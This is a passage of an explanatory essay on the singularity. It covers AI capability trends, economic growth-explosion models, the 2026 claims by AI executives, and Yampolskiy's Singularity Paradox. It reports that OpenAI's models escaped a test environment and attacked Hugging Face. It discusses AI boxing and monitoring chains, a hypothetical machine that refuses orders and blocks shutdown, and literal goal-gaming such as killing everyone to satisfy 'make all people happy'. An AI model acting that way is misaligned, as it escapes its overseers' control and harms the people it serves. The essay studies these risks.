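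In *Time Horizon 1.1*, its update of January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. These figures could mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking, but a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would produce the same pattern. Later estimates are longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months in May 2026, though for the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in June.

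The growth from one hour to 12 hours in about a year fits both kinds of curve. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.3 months passes through both points. So does a curve whose first doubling takes 3.8 months and whose later doublings each take 10 per cent less time than the one before. The second curve reaches infinity in April 2028, when the time horizon on the first is about 2,700 hours, or some 16 months of full-time work.

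By October 2026 the exponential curve should have reached about 55 hours and the accelerating curve about 110. METR can't tell which is closer, because its tests don't extend that far. When it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lower measurements are also uncertain, and a correction in March reduced those of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

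So the data can't yet distinguish an exponential from a curve that reaches infinity. Even to separate the two at their present values, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person between one and three working weeks. Better tests could show whether doublings are still getting shorter, but that alone would not show that the curve reaches infinity, because doubling times also shrink on Kurzweil's double exponential. On that curve they shrink by a smaller percentage each time and never add up to a finite total. To support a date for infinity, METR would have to find that the percentage stays about the same over many doublings.

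## Economists' tests for a singularity in growth

Economists look for a singularity in the growth of output rather than in the abilities of AI models. William Nordhaus of Yale looked for one in American economic data in a paper he circulated in 2015 and later published as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). He uses the accelerating-change school's idea of a singularity, in which information technology keeps improving, replaces labour, and makes the economy grow faster and faster.

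### How easily computing replaces labour

*Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, describes a typical simulation in which the number of workers stays constant and technical progress makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year. The economy's growth rate rises slowly but steadily, even though innovation never speeds up.

That result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch between inputs when prices change. The simulation sets it at 1.25, so when computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 1.25 per cent more of it per worker. A standard equation shows why the number matters so much:

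Y = (w·C^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, C is computing, L is labour and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term becomes negligible as C grows and output rises in proportion to computing. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks towards zero as C grows and output approaches a ceiling set by the number of workers.

Even when σ is above 1, its exact value greatly changes the timing. In this equation, the ratio of computing income to labour income is proportional to (C/L)^ρ. If computing starts with a third of all income, this ratio must rise 18-fold, from 0.5 to 9, for computing's share to reach 90 per cent. With σ at 1.25, computing per worker must grow 1.9 million-fold, which takes about 150 years at 10 per cent a year. With σ at 2, it must grow 324-fold, which takes about 60 years at the same rate.

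### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus derived six signs from his model that should appear in the data as a singularity approaches.

| Pass condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Fail: it was slowing |
| Capital's share of national income rises towards 100 per cent | Right direction, but about a century away |
| Capital goods rapidly become cheaper | Fail: apart from computers, prices fell slowly |
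| The stock of capital grows faster than output | Fail: it was slowly falling relative to output |
| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | Right direction, but more than a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | Fail: it was slowing |

The last condition can hold even when machines replace workers. In the model, labour's share of income falls, but wages still rise because each worker has more and more capital to work with.

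Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near and was unlikely before 2100. His results are good evidence that none was under way when he looked, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because extending the two slow trends that far assumes that σ stays the same. It might not, because an AI system that could do a whole job would be a much closer substitute for a worker than a spreadsheet is.

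### Growth without limit and infinite output

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth keeps accelerating but output is finite on every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type I growth explosion and place Kurzweil's forecast in the same category. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

A Type I explosion follows if machines take over every task in producing goods while technology continues to improve. Output is then A·K, where K is capital and A is its productivity, and the growth rate is

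g + s·A − δ

Here g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose g is 2 per cent, s is 20 per cent, δ is 5 per cent and A starts at 0.4. The economy grows at 5 per cent a year at first. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 13 per cent, and after 70 years growth is 29 per cent.

A Type II explosion can follow if machines take over research as well. In the example that Aghion and colleagues give, A now stands for the stock of ideas, and it grows according to

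dA/dt = K·A^φ

When AI does all the research, output reaches infinity in finite time if φ is above zero, meaning that existing ideas make new ones easier to find, but not if φ is zero or below. Ideas get harder to find, so φ may well be low, though an AI researcher might overcome part of the difficulty by mastering far more of the existing literature than any person can.

Complete automation is unnecessary if σ is exactly 1. Let machines do a share a of the tasks in production and a share b of the tasks in research, and let output be proportional to A^m. Output then becomes infinite in finite time if

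m·b / ((1 − a)·(1 − φ)) > 1

If a, b and φ all equal one half, m only has to exceed one half. (Jones later marked a mistake in the published proof, which the economist Phil Trammell had found and corrected.) If σ is below 1, however, a single essential task that machines can't do is enough to prevent both kinds of explosion.

### When nine-tenths of the work is nearly free

This is the bottleneck argument, which develops an observation William Baumol made in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, its products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Farming and manufacturing have shrunk this way as shares of the economy, while services that are hard to improve have grown. Growth therefore comes to depend on the essential goods and services that improve slowly.

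A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, all done by people, and σ is 0.5. The equation then simplifies to a harmonic mean:

1/Y = the average of 1/y over all tasks

Here y is the output of one task and Y is the output of the whole economy. At first every y is 1, so Y is 1. AI then makes output almost unlimited in 90 per cent of the tasks, and for those tasks 1/y falls almost to zero. The other 10 per cent still contribute 0.1 × 1, so 1/Y is about 0.1 and Y rises only to about 10.

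But if the workers who used to do the automated tasks all move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets ten times as much labour. Then 1/Y is 0.1 × 1/10, or 0.01, and Y is 100. The next table repeats both calculations for other elasticities.

| σ | Output if nobody changes task | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
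| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In every row, the gain happens once. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tenth of the tasks, unless machines take over some of those too.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a formula that corresponds to the middle column. If AI makes tasks that account for a share s of spending infinitely productive, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2 per cent of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. If AI did half of all paid work, which is a third of the economy, at no cost, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, their preferred value. These results hold everything else constant, so they don't allow for programmers retraining as electricians, for example. The right-hand column shows how much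 such moves could matter.

Even a superintelligence might not remove every bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient and are close to thermodynamic limits. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

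### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson made the best-known case for explosive growth in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined it as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, and argued that economics gave no good reason to rule it out this century. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they thought nobody could yet be very confident of it.

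The central argument is about which inputs people can produce more of. A country that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than twice the output. If AI systems can do the work of people, the country can double both and get twice the output. The larger economy can also pay for more research, as in Alexander's loop, so output eventually more than doubles.

Other economists expected AI to add much less to growth, at least at first. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and estimated 0.7 points. Neither estimate is much evidence about Davidson's scenario, in which AI can do nearly everything.

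Theory alone doesn't settle whether growth would explode. Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, found models that lead to each type of explosion, to a permanently higher growth rate, and to lower growth. Aghion and colleagues describe one way growth could fall. If machines did the first step of every invention almost instantly but people had to do the second, each new product would be obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Nobody would earn anything by paying for the human step, so innovation would stop.

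### Which bottlenecks will last

Research since 2025 has mostly focused on bottlenecks. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model the two are substitutes (an elasticity above 1), so more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, the two became complements (an elasticity below 1). The data therefore don't settle whether the elasticity is above or below 1, even in the industry where an intelligence explosion would begin.

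*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the bottleneck argument to AI research. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do some essential research task, people become the limiting factor. If it becomes more capable but no more efficient, the number of automated researchers stays fixed. Sustained acceleration needs high enough returns on both efficiency and capability.

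Physical work is the obvious candidate for a lasting bottleneck outside research. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human work persists even with unlimited computing power if there is at least one essential physical task that machines can't do at any price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that machines would become affordable for such tasks. Once AI had automated most mental work, the rewards for automating manual work would be enormous, and much of the problem would be improving algorithms. Both arguments are conditional, and they disagree about whether robots would remain unable to do some essential work at an affordable price.

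*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a Type II explosion from a different mechanism. In its model, production generates data, which firms use to automate more tasks. If either data or capital stays fixed, the other can produce only finite growth. When both can grow, each speeds the other's growth, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

### Two futures from American data

Jones and Tonetti fitted a model to the historical record. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 per cent lower. In their account, growth came mainly from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster.

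They then simulated the future with σ at 0.3. In one version, machines improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 | 6.1 per cent by 2030 and 9.6 per cent by 2040 |
| Income | 13 per cent above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task |

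Growth explodes only if a measure of how strongly ideas, automation and investment reinforce each other exceeds 1. The measure is 0.95 in the business version and 2.06 in the computer version. A small error could therefore put the business version above 1, though it would hardly change the forecast for the next few decades.

The errors may be large. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft whose numbers may change.

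Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on Jones's work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of his reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. (It quotes 13 per cent for his fastest scenario in that year, evidently from another version of his paper.) Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wider disagreement to the weight economists give to bottlenecks. The speed of automation also matters, because bottlenecks can slow growth for decades if machines take over the last tasks gradually, but not if they do so within a few years.

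### Rerunning the tests

Recent figures allow a rough repeat of some of Nordhaus's tests, and the American economy has not passed the one on productivity. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that American output grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025 while employment grew by only 0.1 per cent. Output per worker therefore rose by about 2.1 per cent. That is good for a single year, but Jones puts American growth at roughly 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years, and The Nightly finds little evidence that AI was responsible for the 2025 rise.

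Capital's share of income has risen, as it would if the economy were approaching a singularity. In Jones and Tonetti's data for private business, it was 35 per cent in 1950, 33 per cent in 2000 and 42 per cent in 2023. If it continued to rise at the rate seen since 2000, it would reach 100 per cent around 2170, which suggests that Nordhaus's estimate of about a century may be too short.

No one seems to have published an update of his figures for the price of capital goods, the ratio of capital to output, information technology's share of capital, or wage growth. The tests on capital require the whole capital stock to outgrow output, or information technology to make up most of that stock. Heavy spending on data centres would not be enough to pass them.

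An economy can also fail these tests and still be heading for a singularity. In one case of the computer-industry simulation, output becomes infinite while capital's share of income stays near 37 per cent, because machines take over new tasks just as their existing products get cheaper. An economist who watched only that share would miss the explosion. Output growth is a better sign, but it can come late. When Jones and Tonetti ran the business version with different assumptions about the last few tasks, one economy exploded and another slowed to very low growth, but the two were indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

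## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has arrived

Economic statistics showed no singularity in 2026, but the heads of several AI companies began to say that one was close or had already started. Most of them didn't say which kind of singularity they meant.

### What Hassabis, Musk and Altman said

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was the most cautious. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by predicting that people would look back and realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). A few hours later, Hassabis said he took the singularity to mean "the era that we're in", according to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*.

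Later that week he gave a fuller answer at Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. He said the singularity is the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a human mind. He expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year, although his earlier remark sounds like a claim about the present. He thought AGI's impact would be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and come ten times faster.

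On 22 July Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote only "We are in the Singularity" on X, without explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that he was replying to a post about recent advances in AI, including an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the podcast Relentless that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He added that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to joke about over lunch. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, but the remarks it quotes don't mention self-improvement.

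Altman had been more careful in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He did write "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", as The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon* reports. But Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, points out that Altman described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code completely autonomously. Altman expected the transformation to be gradual, with each new ability soon becoming routine.

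The essay takes the term "event horizon" from Vinge's school and "takeoff" from believers in an intelligence explosion, but it describes a gradual change that people get used to, which is neither. That change and Hassabis's new era are both closer to Sandberg's phase transition, a shift to a new form of society. In a newsletter comment that appears to be his own, Kelly admits he confused a phase transition with an intelligence explosion, and thinks a phase transition could happen "any day now", long before the singularity.

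### The replies

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "singularity" and nobody but him had asked them to. He is right about Musk's post and Altman's podcast remark, but wrong about Hassabis, whom the president of Stanford had asked for a definition in May. Marcus does call Hassabis's "foothills" the safer claim.

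Marcus then tried several definitions and found that none of them fitted. Kurzweil expects people to merge with computers, and they haven't. People can still see some way into the future, and they can still switch AI off. Nor has AI surpassed the best people at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. For a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus had listed ten tasks, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and by his count AI could do at most two of them. He also cited companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI and were quietly hiring again. But that is evidence about the whole labour market, and AI could still be speeding up AI research.

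Several researchers replied in interviews with Business Insider, which Shivam summarizes. Stuart Russell of Berkeley doubted that Altman believed his own claim, because Altman had said a month earlier that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good objection if the singularity means a full-strength intelligence explosion, but it doesn't apply to the gradual version in the essay. Yampolskiy said that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity".

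Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems can't keep learning as they work. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing such a system to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, made a similar objection. They say "singularity" has a precise meaning that requires both a system that repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. They argue that today's language models fail the first requirement because their internal settings are frozen by the time anyone uses them.

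But Good's loop doesn't need a machine that changes itself, because a frozen model can help design its successor, which can help design the next one. Freezing each model may slow the loop, since nothing the model learns in use carries over, but the loop can still continue. Riemer and Peter also argue that there is "no single ladder" on which people and machines can be compared, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If so, the second part is a problem for them, because "exceeds human intelligence" has no clear meaning unless it means doing better at nearly every task.

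Two other critics held that a singularity requires machines to have purposes of their own. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto said that AI systems "do not want anything". Good and Kurzweil never made this a condition, and Good hoped that the ultraintelligent machine would be docile. A system that took all its goals from people could still cause an intelligence explosion.

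The author James Barrat was the only person in Shivam's summary who agreed with Altman. He thought the Hugging Face attack showed that AI had already "slipped from our control".

### More declarations in November

The announcements resumed on 21 November, when *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Silicon Valley's leaders believed the world had reached a turning point, with AI driving change faster than people can keep up. The next day, Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had unmistakably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity, according to the Romanian report *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (Ziua News, 2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied ironically that superintelligence was here but a car that could drive itself in all conditions was not.

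The occasion was a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams reported the reaction in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Unlike Musk, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a forecast, writing that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might be unable to control it.

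*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) collects other results from the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation, and a historian used GPT-6 Astra to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. If the proofs hold up, they will be strong evidence that AI can do mathematical research. But even a confirmed proof would not show whether AI has reached general superintelligence or can improve itself without limit, as the Ziua News report notes.

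### What each meaning would require

The declarations are easier to judge if each meaning has its own test.

| Meaning | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Broad measures of AI rise faster every year | They rise at a constant rate or slow down |
| Intelligence explosion | AI progress keeps accelerating even when the supply of researchers and chips is fixed | Progress slows when people and chips stop increasing |
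| Prediction horizon | Forecasts that used to work become no better than guesses | Forecasts from a year ago keep coming true |
| Superintelligence | One system beats the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks | Experts still beat every system at many of them |
| Hassabis's new era | AGI arrives by 2031 and transforms society within about a decade | AGI doesn't arrive, or changes little |

No intelligence explosion had been confirmed by late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the feedback loop had about 60 per cent of the strength needed for one. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its code, but said that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that AI was slowly becoming the main source of improvements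 to AI. He added that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, which is true, but the people who made flint tools still did all the designing.

Superintelligence had not been confirmed either, although individual tests are a poor guide because they become outdated so quickly. Live Science cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on which the best model had scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, while people scored close to 100. On 3 September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI had designed. An argument based on the July gap would have been much weaker six weeks later. A list like Marcus's stays useful for longer because it covers many kinds of work.

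The prediction horizon is the hardest to test, because people have always failed to foresee some things. Yampolskiy told Popular Science that AI research was already moving so fast that experts no longer knew the state of the art in their own field. He called this a miniature of the future he expects. But researchers can lose track because too many people are publishing, which doesn't require minds beyond human understanding. Hassabis evidently doesn't think the horizon has arrived, since he told Stanford students what he expected over the next ten years and said only that it was hard to predict beyond that.

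Shorter gaps between model releases need not mean that progress is accelerating, because companies choose when to release a model and what to call it. Shivam reports that the gap between releases of Anthropic's main models fell from 444 days to 186 and then 73, each about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If that trend had continued, the company would have released infinitely many models within the next seven weeks. Instead the gap averaged about 60 days in 2026.

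### The line on the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used, is a better test. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch page, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra works out at about 16 points a year. Progress therefore sped up in 2024, two years before Musk's and Altman's remarks, and the rate has been roughly steady since.

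A steady rise on this index can reflect exponential progress. METR's time horizon has recently been doubling about every four months, and the index rises by about five points in that time, so five-point gains have gone with rough doublings of the time horizon. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since equal gains in rating multiply a player's odds by the same factor. On such a scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and faster growth should bend the line upwards.

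It's too early to rule out a bend in the trend that began in July 2026. If progress had doubled in speed on the day Altman spoke, the best score would have been less than two points above the old line by Astra's release on 3 September, and single models can miss the line by that much anyway. After a year the difference would be 15 points, too large to mistake for noise. In November the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that the new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, but a tie between the two companies doesn't show whether progress has sped up.

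The index is also evidence about the prediction horizon. A line rising 15 points a year from GPT-5's score gives 166 for early September 2026, one point below Astra's actual score. People could still forecast the best model's capability, at least on benchmarks, but they could not have used this forecast to predict that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face.

### Whether a singularity needs an exact date

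The lack of an obvious first day doesn't make Altman's gradual singularity meaningless. Nobody can name the day the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, but it clearly hadn't begun in 1600 and was clearly under way in 1850. Philosophers call such terms vague. "Heap" is another vague term, because a million grains of sand piled together are a heap and one grain isn't, but no particular grain makes the difference.

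The concept of an intelligence explosion is vague in the same harmless way. In 2010 people did all the important work of AI research, so no explosion was under way. Everyone could agree that one was under way if AI systems did all of that work, and each generation arrived sooner and improved on the last by more. People could disagree about the cases in between, but only about things they can measure.

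A claim has no content if the speaker would keep making it whatever happened. Hassabis's claim passes this test, because he would be wrong if 2031 ended without AGI. Altman's essay partly passes, since he describes what full self-improvement would be and admits that AI hasn't reached it. He sets no such limit in his podcast remark. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that on Altman's gradual view, people could treat every new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. If they could also treat a year without new abilities as a pause in the transformation, nothing could count against the claim.

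Musk's declarations have the same weakness. He announced the singularity in July and welcomed people to it again in November, and Marcus traces similar remarks by Musk back to January 2026 and, less explicitly, to 2017. A single event can't have happened on all those dates. Musk may have meant a long process that began years ago, but then his July post announced nothing new.

Bostrom's comparison with a black hole raises a different difficulty, because an event horizon has an exact position but a traveller can't feel themselves crossing it. He told Business Insider that to someone who falls into a large black hole, everything seems the same after the crossing as before, although there is no longer any way back. The neuroscientist Anil Seth likewise told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

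If the singularity is like a black hole's horizon, which a traveller can cross without noticing, then neither Altman's sense that it has arrived nor anyone else's sense that life is normal is evidence of whether it has. But a traveller who knows the black hole's mass and the distance to its centre can calculate where the horizon is. The closest equivalent in AI research is measuring how much each system helps to build the next one.

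The comparison also implies that nobody can turn back after the crossing. A successful worldwide halt to AI development would show that people had not crossed that point. The lack of one doesn't show that they have, since companies may keep going because they want the money, as Marcus says.

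## Yampolskiy's Singularity Paradox

*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), which Roman Yampolskiy presented in 2011, considers what a superintelligence would do with the orders people gave it. People can ask this question even if they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Yampolskiy wrote that researchers who fear for humanity's survival often give the same main reason: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." By "singularity" he meant an intelligence explosion, but the paradox would arise with a superintelligence of any origin.

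### An order to make all people happy

Yampolskiy imagines that scientists build a superintelligence and order it to "make all people happy". Any person would understand this as a request for things like health, wealth, loving relationships and new entertainment. The machine might instead choose one of these methods:

- kill everyone, which leaves no unhappy people
- give every man, woman and child a lobotomy
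- operate on every face to give it a permanent smile
- give everyone a daily mixture of cocaine, ecstasy and other drugs

He thinks there are infinitely many such methods, and that the machine would simply take whichever was fastest or needed the least computation.

The methods fail for different reasons. Killing everyone satisfies the order through a rule of formal logic, under which "all people are happy" is true if there are no people. The surgery produces only a sign of happiness. The drugs are a harder case because they might produce real pleasure, but people also care about things the order left out, such as their health and freedom. A more careful definition of happiness would rule out the killing and the surgery, but it might still allow the drugs.

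### Five groups of remedies

Yampolskiy reviewed dozens of proposals by other writers and sorted them into five groups.

| Group | Examples | Yampolskiy's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention of development | Ban AI research or faster processors | Very unlikely to happen, and a short-term solution at best |
| Restricted deployment | Seal the machine off, or let it only answer questions | Extremely difficult, but might buy time |
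| Incorporation into society | Give machines laws, an economic role, a religion or a human upbringing | Easy to try, but probably of little use |
| Self-monitoring | Build in rules, a chain of AI supervisors or a desire to treat people well | Rules will probably fail and chains are too complex; the desire might work, but nobody knows how to build it in |
| Indirect solutions | Hope that machines need people or turn out friendly, or merge with them | Mostly no solution; merging would probably work, at a high price |

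A ban would have to be global, and no world government exists to pass or enforce it. A single rogue scientist could break even a global ban. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI system that would watch the whole world and stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. Yampolskiy answers that making this system safe would be as hard as making a superintelligence safe.

Yampolskiy suspects that people who want to bring machines into human society are treating them as if they were human. Robin Hanson, for example, thought that people could live alongside intelligent machines that obeyed the law. Yampolskiy replies that even a slightly intelligent machine would find the loopholes in human law, economics and ethics at least as well as people do. Others suggested raising machines like children, but he points out that some children greatly disappoint their parents.

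The self-monitoring group includes the best-known proposal, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids robots from harming humans. Yampolskiy reports a general consensus that no set of rules can cover every situation. Stuart Armstrong suggested a chain of AI systems, each a little less powerful than the one it monitors, ending with a system that people could understand. But a weaker system might misjudge a stronger one, and meaning could be lost between one system and the next.

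Yampolskiy is more hopeful about Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for "Friendly AI". In this proposal, specialized AI systems would first study human nature, then design a superintelligence that pursues what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy thinks an AI system that stayed friendly while improving itself would be very likely to work if someone built it correctly. But nobody knows how to build one, and he doubts that doing so would be easier than building an unfriendly one.

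Among the indirect solutions, Yampolskiy dismisses controlling machines by letting them feel pleasure and pain, because this might only make them better torturers. He thinks the chance of getting a friendly machine by luck is very close to zero. Merging people with machines, through brain implants or by copying minds into computers, would give the machines human common sense. He considers this feasible but warns that people might lose their humanity in the process.

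He also tells readers to prepare for the possibility that the paradox "simply has no solution". Because the search was only beginning, he recommends pursuing many approaches at once, including ones unlikely to succeed.

Most of these remedies do little to address a machine's lack of common sense. A ban or a sealed room would be just as useful against a machine that understood people perfectly but was hostile to them. Only a few, such as Friendly AI and merging, are intended to close the gap between what people order and what they mean.

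### Other uses of the name

Indset and Neukart (2025) use the name differently in *The Singularity Paradox*. Their book is mainly about the tension between the vast possibilities of technology and the danger that people will lose their autonomy, control and relevance, not about misunderstood orders. They propose creating conscious machines, which they call Artificial Human Intelligence, before others develop a superintelligence without consciousness.

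Yampolskiy's paradox also differs from the control dilemma, the claim that a superintelligence must be controlled but cannot be. A machine without common sense could badly misread an order while its owners were still able to switch it off. Another machine might understand and carry out every order for years, then refuse the next one and prevent anyone from stopping it, so its owners would lose control even though it had never misunderstood them.

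### The step that needs defending

It is easier to see where the paradox comes from if we set it out as an argument:

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. Working out what people mean by an order is an intellectual task.
3. So a superintelligence works out what people mean at least as well as any person.
4. A machine that knows what people mean by an order does what they mean.
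5. So a superintelligence does what people mean by an order.

This conclusion contradicts the fear that a superintelligence would obey an order in a way nobody meant, so anyone with that fear must reject part of the argument.

Although "nearly all" tasks leaves room for exceptions, understanding people is unlikely to be one, because a machine that was bad at it would probably also be bad at deceiving people or predicting how they would try to stop it. Such a machine might be brilliant at engineering, and it could be dangerous, but it would not be much of a superintelligence.

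The weak point is the assumption that a machine that knows what people mean will do it. People themselves often know what others mean and do something else. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended, and that knowledge may have helped the lawyer find it. Yampolskiy relied on the same point when he said that machines would exploit loopholes in human laws and ethics, which a machine too dumb to have common sense couldn't do.

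Yampolskiy mentioned the opposite view in his 2012 paper, writing that one could believe a superintelligence must by definition have at least an average person's common sense and "will consequently act accordingly". He didn't answer this objection there, but it assumes that understanding leads to obedience.

### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, made this objection at length. His title refers to Gary Marcus's example of a computer that is programmed to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks such stories are logically incoherent. If a person seriously proposed the drip as the best way to make everyone happy, most people would doubt their sanity, yet in these stories a superintelligence makes the same proposal.

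Bill Hibbard had made the objection more briefly in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined training an AI to recognize smiling faces, and suggested that once it became powerful enough it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. In a reply that Loosemore quotes, Hibbard said Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar objection, counting the ability to interpret what a speaker intends as part of intelligence.

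Loosemore goes further and argues that the machine itself would be contradictory. He says the stories assume a machine that has explicitly stated goals, reasons its way to a plan and never doubts its conclusions, a feature he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". But he argues that a superintelligence would know its reasoning can go wrong, because some of its concepts are vague, its information may be out of date, and it has to cut its calculations short. If its engineers said that the drip must be the result of a design error, it would have to ignore this knowledge of its own fallibility to dismiss them.

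He expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. The new design would weigh many loose constraints together instead of following a few explicit goals. He thinks the roughly seven billion human minds work this way, and says nobody has built a machine with human-level general intelligence that follows a few explicit goals.

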